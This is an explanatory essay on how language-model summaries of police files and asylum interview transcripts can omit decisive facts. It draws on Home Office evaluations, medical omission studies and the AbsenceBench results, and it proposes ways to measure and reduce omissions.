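A document can pass every stage of a review and still have no effect, because the person who decides may read only a summary of the file. Language models now write some of these summaries for police officers and government officials. In the fraud example, the email about the parents' evening might be indexed, ranked highly and correctly labelled, but a prosecutor who reads only a two-page summary of the 300-page file won't learn of the email if the summary omits it.

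### How a correct summary can mislead

The writer of a summary chooses which facts to keep, and a reader who never opens the source misses the rest, just as a review team misses the contents of a document that nobody reads. The writer can also add something the source doesn't contain, which researchers call hallucination when a language model does it. Checking for these additions requires a different method from checking for omissions.

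Suppose a model summarises the police file on the finance manager for the prosecutor who will decide whether to charge him. The file contains 40 material facts, and five of them favour him: he was at the school that evening, a colleague knew his password, the same colleague stayed late, the main witness blamed him for her missed promotion, and he once queried an invoice. The summary keeps 32 of the 40 facts but only one of the five that favour him, the invoice query, perhaps because it mentions the supplier.

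| | In the file | In the summary | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the manager | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Other material facts | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| All material facts | 40 | 32 | 80% |

A colleague who checks each sentence of the summary against the file will find no errors. All 32 facts in the summary are in the file, so its precision is 100%. This check would have caught an invented confession, but it cannot show that the parents' evening is missing, because it covers only what the summary contains. To find an omission, the colleague has to read the whole file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary, list the material facts and look for each one in the summary.

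If the model had dropped eight facts at random, it would have lost one favourable fact on average. The chance of losing four or more would be about one in 290. An agency that summarises thousands of files will see a few such results by chance, but if they keep appearing, the likely cause is the model's instructions. For example, an instruction to summarise "the evidence of the fraud" in two pages favours keeping the invoices and dropping the school.

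### Descriptions of unused material

The police already write short descriptions of unused material in schedules, which help prosecutors decide what to inspect. The defence usually receives the schedule of non-sensitive items. Leveson recommended that, after successful pilots and a positive evaluation, police and prosecutors use AI to write "clear, context-rich summaries" of the listed material.

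The Home Office accepted this with modifications in July 2026. It will work with the agencies on a phased approach and validate the tools in working conditions before any wider use. On the same day, it announced that PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, would pilot tools that summarise digital material automatically, with the aim of extending them to all police forces in 2027. That leaves at most 17 months for the pilots, the evaluation and the start of a national rollout. Neither document sets an acceptable rate of omissions.

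Using a model to describe documents is attractive because an officer who spent a minute on each of the 160,000 relevant documents in the fraud example would need about 2,700 hours. Officers don't always describe documents well, either, and the government admits that the quality of schedules varies significantly between agencies and forces. A model might easily write a more informative entry than "email chain".

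But suppose that in the middle of a 30-message thread about invoice dates, the colleague writes to a friend, "I'll use his login again tonight". The model describes the thread as "emails between finance staff about invoice processing". This is accurate, but it gives the prosecutor no reason to open the thread and the defence no reason to ask for it. Because the description is fluent, readers may also assume that someone has already understood the thread, when a vague description might have made them curious enough to check.

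Other public bodies have started to use AI summaries too. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) lists the courts service and the prosecution service among the bodies that have entered summarising tools in the government's public register of algorithms. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children, now attaches an AI summary to every barring referral, about 1,200 a month. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the service has published no accuracy figure. Eddison-Cook sees a pattern in British policy, in which people still make the decisions but machines increasingly prepare the material those decisions are based on.

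### The asylum interview tool

The best-documented British example comes from immigration. Home Office caseworkers assessing asylum claims may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. The department's Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short document. These aren't criminal cases, but an omission can do similar harm, since a single answer may be the reason a person qualifies for protection.

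The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Over both pilots, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

| What the Home Office measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a transcript | 23 minutes less with the tool (32%) |
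| Summaries removed as inaccurate or incomplete | 9% |
| Users who were not fully confident in the summaries | 23% |
| Users who felt they got the right amount of information | 42% |
| Quality of decisions, from a sample | Similar with and without the tool |

The survey results come from only 26 people, so the 23% is six caseworkers. A more important limitation is that specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the bad 9%. The finding about decision quality therefore applies to summaries they had already checked against the transcript, and can't show what happens when the bad ones get through. The evaluation describes the pilots as small and recommends a full evaluation after deployment.

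The tool became available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, it runs on GPT-4o, the 2024 model also used by the tool in the subpoena study. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but bases its account on ministers' answers and freedom of information replies.

Those replies include later checks, in which Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July and failed 45 (22%). Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists then looked again at 56 summaries and failed 30. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first stage is probably between 17% and 28%. That is well above the pilot's 9%, but the specialists may have applied a different standard, so the comparison doesn't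 prove that the tool has got worse.

Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. This is a smaller problem than the marking scheme, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the collection it covers. Illingworth found that specialists score each summary on five criteria, including whether it left out the most important facts. But a summary fails only if it is inconsistent with the transcript or not useful for getting to know the case. A summary could omit the claimant's account of being arrested, score low for that, and still pass. The 22% failure rate therefore can't be read as a rate of omissions, which might be higher or lower.

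The Home Office says trained caseworkers make all decisions and can't use the tools in isolation. It has also promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year.

### How often summaries leave things out

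Medical researchers have measured omissions more carefully because they can ask clinicians to compare a summary with the record. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from clinical notes that language models had written in 18 set-ups. The 2026 review *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* collects results from several studies, including one by Song and colleagues and one by Grolleau and colleagues.

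| Study | Model | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, 2025 | 18 set-ups | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Based on Llama 3 8B | 1 in 50 notes | 6 in 50 notes |
| Grolleau and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 100 summaries | 25 of 100 summaries |

The rows use different units, so they don't show which model did best. In every row, though, omissions outnumber inventions, by as much as twelve to one. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) analysed 147 comments from ten doctors who used a summarising tool in a hospital records system. They also complained of missing information more often than of hallucinations. An older test, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, found that omissions made up 86% of all errors. Newer models perform better than ChatGPT-4,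 but the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that omissions remained common after inventions had become rare.

Omissions don't always make a summary unsafe. Stanford (2026) reported that the summaries in the Grolleau study, which hospital doctors used when discharging patients, were safe. A doctor who discharges a patient has usually treated that patient and can notice that a drug is missing from the draft, but a prosecutor who has never opened the file can't notice that a summary omits evidence that helps the defendant.

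People also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI-written summary was rated higher in 25 of 70 comparisons, partly because it was better at keeping important information. Asgari and colleagues improved the instructions and the workflow, which brought major errors below the rates earlier studies reported for human note-takers. An agency should therefore compare a tool's summaries with the ones its staff write now.

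None of these medical studies measured omissions in police or court evidence, and a hospital's standards don't guarantee thorough testing. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two of those studies tested the tool on data from another institution, and only one analysed the risks to patients. The Home Office's checks on asylum interviews are closer to a criminal case, but the published results don't separate omissions from other faults.

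A summary can also keep a fact and lose the words that limited it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A conclusion counted as generalised if, for example, it turned "patients in the trial improved" into "the drug helps patients", or added a recommendation. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt asked the models to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those by human experts.

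The same change could distort a witness statement. If a witness said "I think it was him, but it was dark", a summary might state that she identified him. Someone who counts facts would mark the identification as kept, even though the summary left out her doubt, which helps the defendant. Strictly checking each sentence of the summary against the statement can catch this error, because the sentence leads the checker to the right passage, but it can't catch a complete omission. The models in this study date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade has solved the problem. The old results remain directly relevant to the asylum tool, which still uses GPT-4o.

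### Whether a model can spot what is missing

An agency might ask a second model to compare each summary with its source and report any gaps. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a similar task in *AbsenceBench*. They took poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, and removed about a tenth of the lines from each. They then gave 14 models both versions and asked them to list the missing lines. They scored the answers using F1, which combines precision and recall, so a model can't do well by listing every line.

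| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87% | 95% | 31% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 73% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 58% | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 48% | 39% | 42% |

The researchers also gave three models the reverse task of finding foreign lines inserted into the texts, and all three scored about 99.5% on the poems. On poems with missing lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74% without extended reasoning, and the other two scored 33% or less. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' design is responsible, because a language model works by giving weight to pieces of its input, and a missing line leaves no piece to give weight to. When the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 36% on average. The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be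 especially likely to overlook the omission of a single alibi.

These scores, too, come from models that have since been overtaken, so they are weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026. The test also differs from checking a summary. In the test, an ordinary program that compares two files would find every missing line. But a summary rewords its source and leaves out most of the text on purpose, so the checker has to judge which omissions matter.

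The checker can first list the material facts in the file, without seeing the summary, and then ask whether the summary contains each fact. In the manager's case, "Does the summary mention that he was at the school?" is much easier to answer than "Has the summary left anything out?" The method still depends on the list being complete, and a model that overlooks the parents' evening when writing the summary may overlook it again when listing the facts.

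### Whether decision-makers open the source

An omission from a summary does no harm if the decision-maker reads the source anyway. In April 2026 the immigration minister told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Alsherif and Deen object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, but neither is evidence of what caseworkers do when they are busy.

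If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and 49 minutes with it. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the saving may also come from faster reading, since people read more quickly when they already know the outline. Some caseworkers in the pilot used the summary to remind themselves of a case. Others saved little time because the summary gave no references to the transcript, which suggests that they went back to look things up.

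The Home Office asked caseworkers about over-reliance in 11 interviews, and none thought that the summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because people can't report the influence of a fact they never saw. The number of complaints is equally hard to interpret. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists failed 45 of 203 sampled summaries, so many more than seven bad ones must have reached caseworkers, who either didn't notice or didn't report them.

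An agency has two better ways to measure whether caseworkers read the transcript. The software can record whether each caseworker opened it, for how long, and whether they did so before or after reading the summary. The agency could also run an experiment on closed cases, giving two groups of caseworkers the same transcript but leaving a decisive fact out of one group's summary. If both groups reach the same decisions, they are reading the transcript. If they don't, the difference shows how many decisions a missing fact can change.

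### Applying the lessons of document review

Several methods from document review carry over to summaries, and some of them are much cheaper to use there.

An agency should decide in advance what a summary must not miss. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) did this for heart failure, using a fixed list of items that matter for treating the disease. The researchers asked the model about each item separately and linked its answers to the original records. Doctors in a small pilot often reviewed records faster with these summaries and were no less accurate. For the manager's file, the headings could be the kinds of exculpatory evidence listed earlier, such as alibi, another person's guilt and witness bias. Every heading would need an entry, even if only "nothing found". Like the markers in *AbsenceBench*, a "nothing found" entry gives the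 reader something visible to question, but it can also give false reassurance if the model missed the evidence.

With a separate run for evidence against the leading account, the model doesn't have to leave out one kind of fact to make room for the other. In the manager's case, the model would go through the file again, without the first summary, and collect everything that points away from him. If it found three of the four missing facts, favourable recall would rise from 20% to 80%, but overall recall only from 80% to 88%. The results should go on a separate page, because merging them into a two-page summary would force the model to choose between the facts again. In an asylum case, where the caseworker starts without a leading account, one run could collect evidence for the claim and another could collect evidence against it.

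Testing should measure recall of facts, because a fluent summary can still omit them. Deschepper notes in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* that automated scores often fail to capture whether a medical summary is relevant and safe. A better test is to have someone who hasn't seen the summary read the source and list its material facts. Suppose an agency did this for 40 files like the manager's, each with five favourable facts. If the summaries contained 40 of those 200 facts, favourable recall would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%. If each file took 72 minutes to read, like an asylum transcript, the reading would take 48 hours. Adding a second reader would double that time but would show how far people agree about which facts are material.

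Planted facts are useful because a model can summarise the same file many times. A tester can add a sentence about an appointment at a school to a copy of the file and check whether the new summary mentions it. The tester can then move the sentence from page 3 to page 40, put it inside a long answer or word it less directly. After 30 such tests, the agency will know which positions and wordings cause the model to leave the fact out.

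If every statement in the summary cites its source passage, the software can also highlight the passages that no statement cites. The prosecutor could then skim the unused parts of the file in a few minutes and might notice the school's email. The designers of the asylum tool left citations out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, so caseworkers couldn't trace errors or gaps. Citations don't reveal a missing qualification, however, when the summary cites the passage that contains it but leaves out only part of that passage.

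The person with the most to lose from a decision is often the best at spotting what a summary leaves out. An asylum claimant can correct the record of the interview, but the Home Office neither shows claimants the summary nor tells them that AI has produced one. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, denying claimants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries might breach data protection law. Claimants could read a two-page summary with their lawyer and add, in their own words, anything that is missing. The caseworker should see the addition next to the summary, so that the model can't leave it out.

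This is harder in a criminal case. Before charge, showing the manager a summary of the police file could reveal the investigation and help a guilty suspect prepare a story. After charge, the defence sees the non-sensitive schedule and could propose corrections to its descriptions, but only for documents it already knows, such as the manager's own emails. It can't correct the description of the thread in which the colleague mentions the login.

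### Where the comparison with document review fails

Facts are much harder to count than documents. One person might treat "he was at the school at seven and the login was at 7.15" as one fact, and another as two. The second person would then have 41 facts in the file and a different recall figure. A summary may also include both the school time and the login time, but so far apart that the reader doesn't connect them. Recall doesn't measure emphasis either, so a summary could contain all five favourable facts and still mislead by putting them in a last paragraph after two pages of accusation.

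Summaries are safer than document review in some ways. A person can read a whole 300-page file, unlike a collection of four million documents, so an agency can find out exactly what its summaries leave out. Ordinary sampling also works for the manager's file, because favourable facts occur there at a rate of one in eight, compared with one in 100,000 for exculpatory documents in the fraud collection. An omission is also easier to repair, because the decision-maker knows that the source exists and can open it.

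Descriptions on a disclosure schedule have few of these advantages. In the fraud example, the model would write 160,000 of them, and most prosecutors would open only a small share of the documents described. Descriptions that omit an exculpatory sentence might be as rare as the exculpatory documents. A random check of a few hundred entries would show whether the descriptions are generally accurate, but it would probably include none of the entries that matter most to the manager. Besides random checks, the PoliceAI pilots will therefore need to plant sentences that favour the defence in ordinary threads and count how many of the descriptions mention them.
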